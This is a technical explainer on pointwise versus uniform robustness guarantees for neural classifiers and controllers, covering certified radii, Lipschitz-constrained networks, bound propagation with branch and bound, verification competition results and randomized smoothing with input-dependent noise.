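# Pointwise and uniform robustness guarantees for learned classifiers and controllers

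## Margins that vary with the input and margins that hold everywhere

A robustness guarantee for a learned model is a proof that a small change to the input cannot change the output by more than a stated amount. A pointwise guarantee gives each input its own safe size of change, which may be much smaller for some inputs than for others. A uniform guarantee gives one safe size of change, or one bound on the change in output, for every input in a stated domain. Anyone deciding whether a neural network may read medical scans or steer an aircraft needs to know which kind of guarantee it has, because the two rule out different failures and a uniform guarantee is sometimes impossible.

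The subject grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model gets wrong even though they look to a person just like inputs it handles correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to two groups working independently. One group, working in computer security, searched for inputs that evade a classifier, and the other found the same weakness in deep image networks. Many later defences withstood the attacks their designers had tried but failed against stronger ones, which is a large part of why researchers turned to proofs.

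### Classifiers, controllers and verifiers

A classifier f uses a score function F, which takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns a score for each class. The classifier then picks the class with the top score. In the usual networks, the scores change continuously with the input, but the label changes only when another class's score overtakes the top one.

A controller maps the measured state of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, to an action such as a braking force. The action changes the state, and the controller measures the new state and acts again, so the controller and system form a closed loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an entrant, CORA, that handles both open-loop and closed-loop verification. In open-loop use,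 it checks only the network's outputs, for instance that noisy images still get the right label. In closed-loop use, it checks the system's behavior over a period of time, for instance that a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance.

A perturbation is a change added to the input, and a norm, written ‖·‖, is a rule for measuring its size. The maximum norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is straight-line length. The choice of norm can greatly change the measured size. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by one brightness unit gives a perturbation of size 1 in the maximum norm and 28 in the Euclidean norm. All inputs within distance r of x form the ball of radius r around x.

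A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim about it and tries to settle the claim. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the two standard requirements, soundness (every claim the verifier declares true is true) and completeness (it declares every true claim true). Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. But an unsound verifier is worse than none, so the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for a timeout. The organisers often can't independently determine the right answer, so a false "proved" can go undetected if no rival verifier finds a counterexample. For this reason, one benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) contains planted counterexamples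 that the usual search methods have trouble finding.

### The margin at one input

The standard definition of a pointwise margin comes from Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They call a classifier f (x, ε)-robust if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The "pointwise robustness" of f at x is then

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust },

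where inf means the greatest lower bound. Put geometrically, ρ(f, x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. This is the pointwise margin. It belongs to the model and the input together, and it concerns stability only: a model that is wrong at x can have a large margin there, and will then be wrong throughout the ball.

Bastani and colleagues summarise the margins of many inputs with two statistics. Both use a threshold ε, the distance within which an input should have no adversarial examples. Adversarial frequency is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a margin of at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average margin among those inputs, so a smaller number means a worse failure. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a network with low frequency and a very small severity value is robust on most inputs, but tiny perturbations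 can change its output on the rest.

Computing the margin ρ exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. The approximation uses the fact that a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero) is piecewise linear. It searches only the linear piece that contains x for the nearest point where the second-ranked class scores as high as the first. This search is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. It finds real adversarial examples but cannot rule out closer ones in other pieces, so it can overstate the margin but never understate it.

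In these results, the estimate depended heavily on the search method. For LeNet, a small digit-reading network with 99.08% test accuracy, an earlier search method estimated the adversarial frequency at 1.32% for perturbations of up to 20 units on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the linear program estimated it at 7.15%. When Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet for two rounds on the earlier method's adversarial examples, that method's estimate fell to 0.99% but the linear program's fell only to 6.97%, because retraining had made the network resistant to just one search method. A larger network for small colour photographs, with 91.31% test accuracy, had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 units, so well over half of its inputs could be given another label, on average by changing pixels by less than three brightness levels.

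Verification tools usually check robustness at a radius fixed in advance. A classifier is locally robust at x for a given ε if its label is constant on the ball of radius ε around x, meaning that the pointwise margin at x exceeds ε. A typical competition instance consists of one image, one ε and a time limit. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that somebody has to choose ε, and that no single value suits every input. A classifier should tolerate fairly large perturbations of a point deep inside a class, but near the border between two classes it may be reasonable to require only a tiny radius.

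Their measurements on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network support this. They took five arbitrary inputs and checked whether any score could change by as much as a given tolerance within an input radius of 0.018. Three of the five inputs passed at a tolerance of 0.01, four at 0.02, and all five at 0.03. Five inputs are too few to support conclusions about the network as a whole, but they show that its sensitivity varies across its domain.

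### One radius for the whole domain

The uniform margin of f on a domain D is the smallest pointwise margin found there, or more exactly the greatest lower bound of ρ(f, x) over all x in D. If it is positive, every smaller radius is safe at every input at once. The two guarantees use the same words in a different order:

- Pointwise: for every input x in D there is a radius r > 0 such that every input within r of x has the same label as x.
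- Uniform: there is a radius r > 0 such that, for every input x in D, every input within r of x has the same label as x.

A pointwise guarantee allows the margin r to depend on the input x, while a uniform guarantee requires a single r that holds for every x. The uniform guarantee implies the pointwise one, but the converse is false.

The order of "for every" and "there is" in a claim also affects how hard it is to check. Wurm (2026) observes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that a property of a piecewise linear network is a logical sentence about real numbers, and that the alternations between "for every" and "there is" at the front of the sentence limit how hard the property can be to check. Once r is fixed, the uniform claim contains only "for every", so a single pair of inputs can refute it. Replacing a "for every" with a "there is" can move a problem to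 a higher level of complexity. Wurm's example is the backdoor, a trigger pattern that works on every input. If a standard conjecture of complexity theory holds, deciding whether a backdoor exists, with trigger values drawn from a fixed finite list, is strictly harder than certifying robustness and can't be done with a modest number of robustness queries.

Global robustness fixes a distance r in advance and requires any two inputs in the domain within r of each other to get the same label. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) class it as a property of two runs of the network, since neither input is given beforehand. An ordinary classifier on an ordinary domain cannot satisfy this condition, even though it seems a natural requirement for a deployed classifier.

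The proof takes a few lines. Let D be convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and suppose f gives different labels to two inputs a and b in D. Pick any radius r > 0, as small as you like. Choose a whole number n larger than ‖a − b‖/r and cut the segment from a to b into n equal steps:

x₀ = a, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = b, with ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ = ‖a − b‖/n < r.

Every xₖ lies in D. If r were safe at each of them, x₁ would have the same label as x₀, x₂ the same label as x₁, and so on, until b had the same label as a. But a and b have different labels, so r is unsafe at some point on the segment. Since r was arbitrary, the uniform margin is zero. The argument does not depend on the network, the number of classes or the norm, so more training data or a better architecture will not make the uniform margin positive.

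If we repeatedly halve the segment and keep the half whose ends have different labels, the halves shrink to a single point. Differently labelled inputs lie arbitrarily close to that point, so its pointwise margin is zero. Such points make up the decision boundary, which *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the inputs where an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the label. So even the pointwise statement, read strictly, fails on a convex domain. But it fails only on the boundary, which has zero volume for a ReLU network, so an input drawn from a smooth distribution almost never lands there. The inputs with a margin below some fixed r fill a band along the boundary, and adversarial frequency is the probability of landing in that band.

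Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same impossibility and illustrate it with a single-feature classifier trained on 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and on 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The learned threshold is about 0.6946, so the margin is about 0.69 at the input 0, 0.29 at 0.4, and only 0.0054 at 0.7. The classifier tolerates no perturbation at the threshold itself, but someone who checked only the training points would report that it tolerates any perturbation below 0.0054.

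They conclude from this that robustness certification is futile and that the competition's practice of sampling images from a data set is misguided. The proof does not support that conclusion. A certificate at 0.7 applies only to that input, and perturbations below 0.0054 do leave its label unchanged, whatever happens at the threshold. The proof does count against reading a test-set result as a statement about the whole domain. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it is common to "estimate" global robustness in this way, from local checks on a finite set of inputs.

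Rounding the inputs to a grid does not help much either. On images with whole-number brightness values, any radius below one brightness level is trivially safe because no other image lies that close. At a radius of one level, the chain argument applies again, since changing one pixel by one level at a time can turn an image of one class into an image of another.

A classifier can have a positive uniform margin if the domain has no inputs in a wide enough gap between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that if a classifier is locally robust with radius r at two inputs and labels them differently, the inputs must be more than 2r apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within r of both and need both labels. Whether real photographs or sensor readings have such gaps between classes is an empirical question, and a verifier that works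 on a box of possible inputs does not assume that they do.

Researchers who want a global guarantee on a connected domain therefore change the requirement. Leino and colleagues let the model abstain near the boundary, Athavale and colleagues exempt low-confidence outputs, and Katz and colleagues bound the change in the continuous scores instead of constraining the label.

### When positive margins have a positive minimum

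In one standard case, a pointwise guarantee implies a uniform one. Suppose a set is bounded and closed (it contains its boundary), and the margin is continuous on the set and positive at every point. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum at some point m. The margin at m is positive and no other point has a smaller one, so it can be used as a uniform margin for the whole set.

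Suppose a classifier gives each input x between 0 and 1 the score 2x − 1, and labels it "yes" when the score is zero or more and "no" otherwise. The label changes at x = 0.5, so the margin is |x − 0.5|. This function is continuous and the interval is closed and bounded, so if the margin were positive at every input, it would have a positive minimum. But the margin at 0.5 is zero. If we remove that point, every remaining input has a positive margin, but the set is no longer closed. The margins at 0.51, 0.501 and 0.5001 shrink towards zero, so the pointwise guarantee holds but the uniform one does not. If we instead remove every input closer than 0.1 to the midpoint, the remaining set is closed and its smallest margin is 0.1, so the uniform guarantee holds. A classifier can therefore get a uniform margin by abstaining near the boundary, but in this example it gives no answer on a fifth of the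 interval.

A controller that picks from a small set of actions is a classifier, so the impossibility proof applies to it unchanged. A controller with a continuous action has no boundary at which the output must jump, and its margin can instead measure how large an error in the measured state the closed loop tolerates while still moving towards its target. Suppose a system's position x changes at a rate equal to the controller's command, and the controller commands −x to bring the position to zero. If the sensor reads x + e, the command becomes −(x + e), and the position still moves towards zero as long as |e| < |x|, so the margin at x is |x|.

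At the target itself this margin is zero, since any error there pushes the system away. But for positions between 0.1 and 1 the smallest margin is 0.1, so if the sensor's error always stays below 0.1, the system will keep approaching until it is within 0.1 of the target. For larger systems, engineers obtain such margins from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall along every trajectory. The controller's margin is zero only at a known point, where small departures may do no harm, while a classifier's boundary runs through the middle of the domain, between inputs that need different answers.

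The minimum argument proves that a positive radius exists but does not show how large it is. The theorem would hold even for a radius of one billionth, which is too small to be useful.

### A uniform rate is a different thing

The most common uniform quantity in this literature is a rate. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all pairs of inputs, the change in F is at most L times the distance between them:

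‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

A Lipschitz constant L that holds over the whole domain does not guarantee a uniform positive margin. The score 2x − 1 has slope 2 at every input, so L = 2 everywhere, but the margin is |x − 0.5|, which falls to zero at x = 0.5.

To get a margin from the rate, one divides a score by it. At x = 0.9 the score is 0.8 and changes by at most 2 per unit of input, so the input must move by at least 0.4 for the score to reach zero. At x = 0.51 the same calculation gives 0.01. A single uniform rate therefore gives a different safe radius at each input. The label itself has no finite rate. Brau and colleagues note that every Lipschitz function is continuous, so no classifier with more than one label can be Lipschitz, and the phrase "Lipschitz classifier" always refers to the scores.

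In this example the computed radius happens to equal the true margin. Cubing the score, to (2x − 1)³, changes no labels and therefore no margins, because margins depend only on where the label changes. The slope now runs from 0 at the midpoint to 6 at the ends, so L = 6, and the computed radius falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 at x = 1 and from 0.1 to little more than 0.001 at x = 0.6. These smaller radii are all valid, but they understate the true margins. Brau and colleagues call a model a signed distance classifier if its score equals its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The computed radius is exact for such a model, as it is here with the score x − 0.5.

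For a continuous output, the Lipschitz constant L gives a uniform guarantee. If a controller's command has L = 2, a sensor error of 0.01 shifts the command by at most 0.02 in every state, including the target. A tolerance η on the command gives a safe radius of η/L everywhere. Continuity on a closed and bounded domain ensures that such a radius exists for each tolerance, and the Lipschitz constant lets us calculate one.

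The Lipschitz condition is stronger than checks around sample points because it must hold for all inputs. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) tested a bound on the network's response only in small balls around the training points, because of the verifier's limits. Any violation found there would also have violated the Lipschitz bound, but a network could pass every test and still respond too sharply in a state that the training data missed. Even the full Lipschitz bound would not have established how the drone flies, since each error in a command changes the state from which the controller computes the next one.

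## How a classifier's margin is certified one input at a time

The exact pointwise margin usually takes too much computation to find, so certification methods compute a lower bound on it, called the certified radius. No perturbation smaller than this radius can change the label, though the true margin may be much larger. A Lipschitz certificate divides the gap between the top two scores by a bound on how fast that gap can close. Bound propagation computes bounds on the network's outputs for a box of inputs at once. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote over noisy copies of the input. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network per input, while smoothing commonly takes 100,000.

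The methods also tend to use different norms. Most verification tools work with the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders. Radii in the two norms are hard to compare. In a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers, a Euclidean radius of 36 brightness levels covers a change of 36 levels to any single number, but not a one-level shift of all the numbers, which has a Euclidean size of about 55.

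### Dividing the score gap by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L, with inputs and scores both measured in the p-norm (p = 2 is the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ the maximum norm). Brau and colleagues give the certified radius at x as

r(x) = (top score − second score) / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the Euclidean norm, q is also 2, so the factor 2^(1/q) is √2, or about 1.414. If L = 1 and the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the gap is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99.

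The factor is √2 because both scores can move at once. A perturbation of length d moves the list of scores by at most L·d. The gap closes fastest if the top score falls and the second score rises by the same amount a. That move has Euclidean length √2·a, so a is at most L·d/√2, and the gap closes by 2a, which is at most √2·L·d. If the change in scores is measured in the maximum norm instead, each score can move by the full L·d, so the factor is 2. With L = 1 in that norm, the same scores would give a radius of 0.7.

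The calculation needs only the scores, which the classifier computes anyway, and L, which is the same for every input. Finding a useful L is the hard part. Every network built from the usual layers, apart from attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound. The Euclidean constant is 1 for a ReLU, and for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, it is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.

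This product is a valid bound but often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Even with a ReLU between them, the pair never stretches a distance, so its true constant is 1. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, which would be correct only if the direction the first layer stretches most were also the one the second layer stretches most. In a ten-layer network where each layer has constant 2, the product is 1,024, so a score gap of 1.4 gives a radius below 0.001.

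Designers avoid the problem by building layers that don't stretch anything. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every length, and a product of a hundred orthogonal matrices still has constant 1. Training would normally destroy this property, since a gradient step changes each entry of the matrix without regard to the others. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint:

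- **In the loss.** A penalty grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. This is simple, but the matrix ends up only close to orthogonal, so the bound on L is no longer strict.
- **In the parameters.** Training adjusts free numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions the free number can be an angle t, and the matrix is the rotation by t. Whatever value of t training arrives at, the layer has constant 1. For larger matrices, one formula subtracts the transpose of a free matrix from the matrix itself and takes the matrix exponential of the result.
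- **In the optimiser.** Each training step multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, so the matrix never leaves the orthogonal set.

The best results so far come from the last approach. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) noticed that the rotations in each step are tiny when the network is large, so the first few terms of a power series approximate them well. Small errors build up, so the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. They also had to replace convolutions, the layers that usually combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels one step sideways, up or down.

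A small L helps little if the score gaps are also small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. A standard network has a gap of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. To get radii like this, training has to penalise every example whose gap is below √2·L·ε, the gap that a radius of ε requires. The designer therefore picks a target radius before training, and the choice affects accuracy.

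Results are usually summarized by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. The table gives Hu and colleagues' best figures for Euclidean radii, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The two CIFAR sets contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

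| Data set | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The training data for the CIFAR models also included synthetic images from a generative model. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a second model for a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. Its accuracy without perturbation fell to 41.0%, and it certified 22.4% of the test images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. Both ImageNet models have two billion parameters. On a 400-class subset, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, so larger models may do better.

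These certificates exist only for networks designed and trained for the purpose. They can't easily be added to an existing model because its layer product is usually too large. Transformers are a particular problem because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the rate of change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

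### Pushing a box of inputs through the network

Bound propagation works on networks trained in the ordinary way, and a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let the score of class A minus the score of class B be

G = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

At the input (0, 0) both neurons output zero, so G = 2.5 and the label is A. The label stays A for all x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 if G stays positive throughout this box, which is the ball of radius 1 in the maximum norm.

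The simplest calculation carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer:

1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2.
2. A ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2.
3. G is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

A negative lower limit is inconclusive. Here it comes from assuming that h₁ and h₂ both equal 2, which is impossible because h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1). The calculation kept separate limits for each neuron, so it didn't account for both neurons depending on the same x₂.

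Linear bounds keep some of that information. When a ReLU's input z runs from −2 to 2, its output never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins its values at the two ends. Substituting this line for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the lower limit on G improves to −0.5. The limit is still negative because the line overestimates the ReLU in the middle, giving 1 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0.

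Branch and bound removes this remaining error by treating the two signs of a ReLU's input as separate cases, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 2, so G is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but the line for h₂ still allows G to be as low as −0.5, so the verifier splits this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and G is at least 0.5. Otherwise, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so G is at least 0.5. G is positive in all three cases, so the label is A throughout the box.

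This procedure is complete because the splitting has to end. Once the verifier has fixed the sign at every neuron, the network is linear on the remaining part of the box, and a linear program either finds a real counterexample or shows that there is none. But n neurons whose sign can vary over the box, called unstable neurons, can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* attributes the exponential running time to the number of unstable neurons. It describes a verifier that cut the time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5 on average by examining similar images together.

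How hard a margin is to certify also depends on how the network is written down. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Every pointwise margin stays the same, but the proofs become harder.

A verifier checks whether a classifier is robust at one radius, and bisection uses the results to find a certified radius. In the example, suppose we know that the margin at (0, 0) is less than 3. The verifier tests 1.5 and finds a counterexample, so the margin is at most 1.5. It then proves robustness at 0.75 and 1.125, finds a counterexample at 1.3125, and proves robustness at 1.21875. After these five queries, the certified radius is 1.21875, and the margin is at most 1.3125. Each further query halves the interval between these bounds. The true margin is 1.25, because G can fall to 2.5 − 2r on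 a box of radius r.

Without splitting, the certified radius is smaller. Separate limits for each neuron give 2.5 − 4r, which is positive only for r below 0.625. The linear bounds give 2.5 − 3r and a radius of about 0.83. Multiplying the two layers' Lipschitz constants in the maximum norm gives 2 × 2 = 4, and so a radius of 2.5/4 = 0.625. All these radii are correct lower bounds for the same network at the same input, so a small certified radius may come from a fragile network or from a loose method.

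### What verification tools can settle

The yearly VNN-COMP contest is the best public record of what these tools can do. Nearly all of its leading entrants combine bound propagation with splitting. α,β-CROWN, the regular winner, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. These bounds require a line below each ReLU as well as one above. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works as the lower line, so the program adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. Another entrant, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron signs is impossible, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way.

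In 2025 the main track had 16 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report these results under the rule that a counterexample must break the property exactly:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 |
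| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

SobolBox samples the box and searches for the extremes of the output, so each of its 1,122 "proofs" means that a careful search found no counterexample. Its count therefore isn't comparable to the others. The zeros in the last column also depend on the rule for accepting counterexamples, since rounding can change the network's output from one machine to another.

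The 2026 contest was larger, with thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools.

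The time limits indicate roughly how long each input takes. The 2026 main track allowed 132 hours in total, an average of about 140 seconds per instance. The limit was 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier in the 2025 rules and 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 photograph. Each limit applies to one yes-or-no question, so ten steps of bisection could take ten times as long. That is too slow for every frame from a car's camera, which is one reason to look for proxies for a certificate that are faster to compute.

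The number of solved instances measures the tools' ability and is weak evidence of how robust networks are in general. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify, and about 18% of its instances have known adversarial examples. Some perturbations are also extremely small, as in the MetaRoom benchmark, which tests whether an indoor object classifier keeps its label when the camera moves by up to, for example, 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Proving this is an achievement for a verifier, but a robot's camera will move much further.

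Network size also limits what can be certified. The two vision transformers in the contest have about 70,000 parameters each, and their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed on them. The contest also includes larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its instances allow only a single pixel to change.

### Voting over noisy copies

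Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an input x, the method adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under this noise. If f gives that label with probability p, the Euclidean certified radius of g at x is

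r(x) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, while p = 0.6 gives only 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13. If p is one half or less, the method certifies nothing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, credit the formula to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who published it in 2019.

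The certified radius comes from the worst case among base classifiers f with the same p. For a given direction, the smoothed classifier g is easiest to fool when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with x on the winning label's side. For a share p of the noisy copies to land on that side, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. As the input moves towards the boundary, this share falls, reaching one half at the boundary. No other base classifier with the same p can lose its majority sooner, so g's prediction cannot change within that radius, whatever the structure of f.

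The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for every base classifier. Dividing it by that constant gives the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The bound on the rate of change is the same across the whole domain, but the radius depends on the vote at each input. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the base classifier f may still change its label under a tiny perturbation of x.

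Nobody can compute p exactly in practice, so the method estimates it from a sample. The standard procedure runs f on 100,000 noisy copies, counts how often f returns the winning label, and computes a lower confidence limit for p. The limit exceeds p with probability at most α, a small number that the user chooses. Suppose f returns the winning label for 90% of the copies and α is 0.001. The lower limit is then about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p were known to be exactly 0.9. With 1,000 copies, the same share gives a radius of only about 0.55. If the lower limit is below one half, the procedure abstains.

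Each certificate is wrong with probability at most α, because the sampled noise may happen to favour the winning label. This bound holds however typical or unusual the input is. A user who certifies 10,000 inputs with α = 0.001 will overestimate p for at most ten of them on average.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all k copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is α^(1/k), which is less than 1. For α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies it is about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 no input can get a radius above 1.91, however far it is from the boundary. The cap is 1.23 with 1,000 copies and only 2.17 with a million, so the practical way to certify larger radii is to increase σ.

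The main objection to smoothing is the computing time it requires. Chen and colleagues report that standard certification of their ImageNet test images with σ = 1 took 962 minutes. Their method first makes a rough estimate of p from a small sample, then looks up the smallest sample size that keeps the loss of radius below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, the time fell to 250 minutes and the average certified radius was 0.958. Using a smaller sample of equal size for every input gave an average radius of 0.917 in the same time. The improvement comes from giving more samples to inputs with a high p, where the radius is most sensitive to the confidence limit. Many inputs still need tens of thousands of runs.

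### When the noise level depends on the input

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe the problems with using the same σ for every input. A small σ limits the certified radius, even for inputs deep inside a class, while a large σ obscures the image and lowers accuracy. A large σ also harms some classes more than others. If a class occupies a small or sharply pointed region, most noisy copies of its members land outside that region, and the vote goes to a neighbouring class.

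To remedy this, several researchers proposed letting σ depend on the input, with little noise near the decision boundary and more noise far from it. They kept using the formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p) with the local value of σ, which makes the certificates invalid. The formula assumes that the votes at x and at a perturbed input x′ use the same noise. When σ depends on the input, x′ gets its own noise level, so a different smoothed classifier labels it.

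High dimension makes this mismatch severe. Gaussian noise in N dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√N. For a CIFAR photograph N is 3,072, so the noise has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, when σ = 0.5, and about 24.9 when σ = 0.45. The noisy copies from the two settings therefore lie on two thin shells that hardly overlap. A base classifier could return "cat" on the outer shell and "dog" on the inner one. At x, with σ = 0.5, nearly every copy would then be classified as "cat", and the formula would give a large radius. At an almost identical input where the system uses σ = 0.45, nearly every copy would be classified as "dog".

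Súkeník and colleagues work out how similar the noise levels must be. Let σ₀ be the level at x and σ₁ a lower level at the perturbed input. Nobody can certify the pair from p alone if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/N)).

For a CIFAR photograph with p = 0.999, the right-hand side is 0.951. A sharper version of the bound gives the ratios below. Certification fails at any smaller ratio, even if the two inputs are almost identical.

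| Data set | Numbers per image | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

So on ImageNet with p = 0.999, a drop of just over half a percent in the noise level is too much. Increases in the noise level have a similar limit.

A valid method therefore needs a limit on how fast σ can vary. Súkeník and colleagues require a constant s such that, for all pairs of inputs,

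|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ s · ‖x − x′‖.

This is a Lipschitz condition on the logarithm of σ, so at distance d from x the noise level is between σ₀·e^(−sd) and σ₀·e^(sd). For each distance, the certifier then checks whether any base classifier with the observed p could lose the vote at a noise level in that range. The certified radius is the smallest distance at which this is possible.

The limit is restrictive. For a CIFAR photograph with p = 0.999 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55 if σ is the same everywhere. If σ varies and we want a certified radius of just 1, no input within that distance may have a level below 0.953 × 0.5. The rate condition alone ensures this only if s is at most 0.048, or about 5% per unit of distance. In practice s must be smaller still, because the ratios in the table don't account for the perturbation itself. Súkeník and colleagues built a noise function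 that obeys such a limit and tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they say the design needs further improvement. Giving each input its own noise level thus depends on a uniform condition over the whole domain, and in high dimensions that condition allows little variation in the levels.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rate limit by using the same noise levels for a clean image x and every perturbed version of x that the certificate covers. A small neural network chooses a separate level for each pixel of x. With the levels fixed, rescaling the coordinates reduces the problem to ordinary smoothing. If ordinary smoothing gives radius R, the new certificate covers every perturbation δ whose norm is at most R after each coordinate is divided by its own noise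 multiplier.

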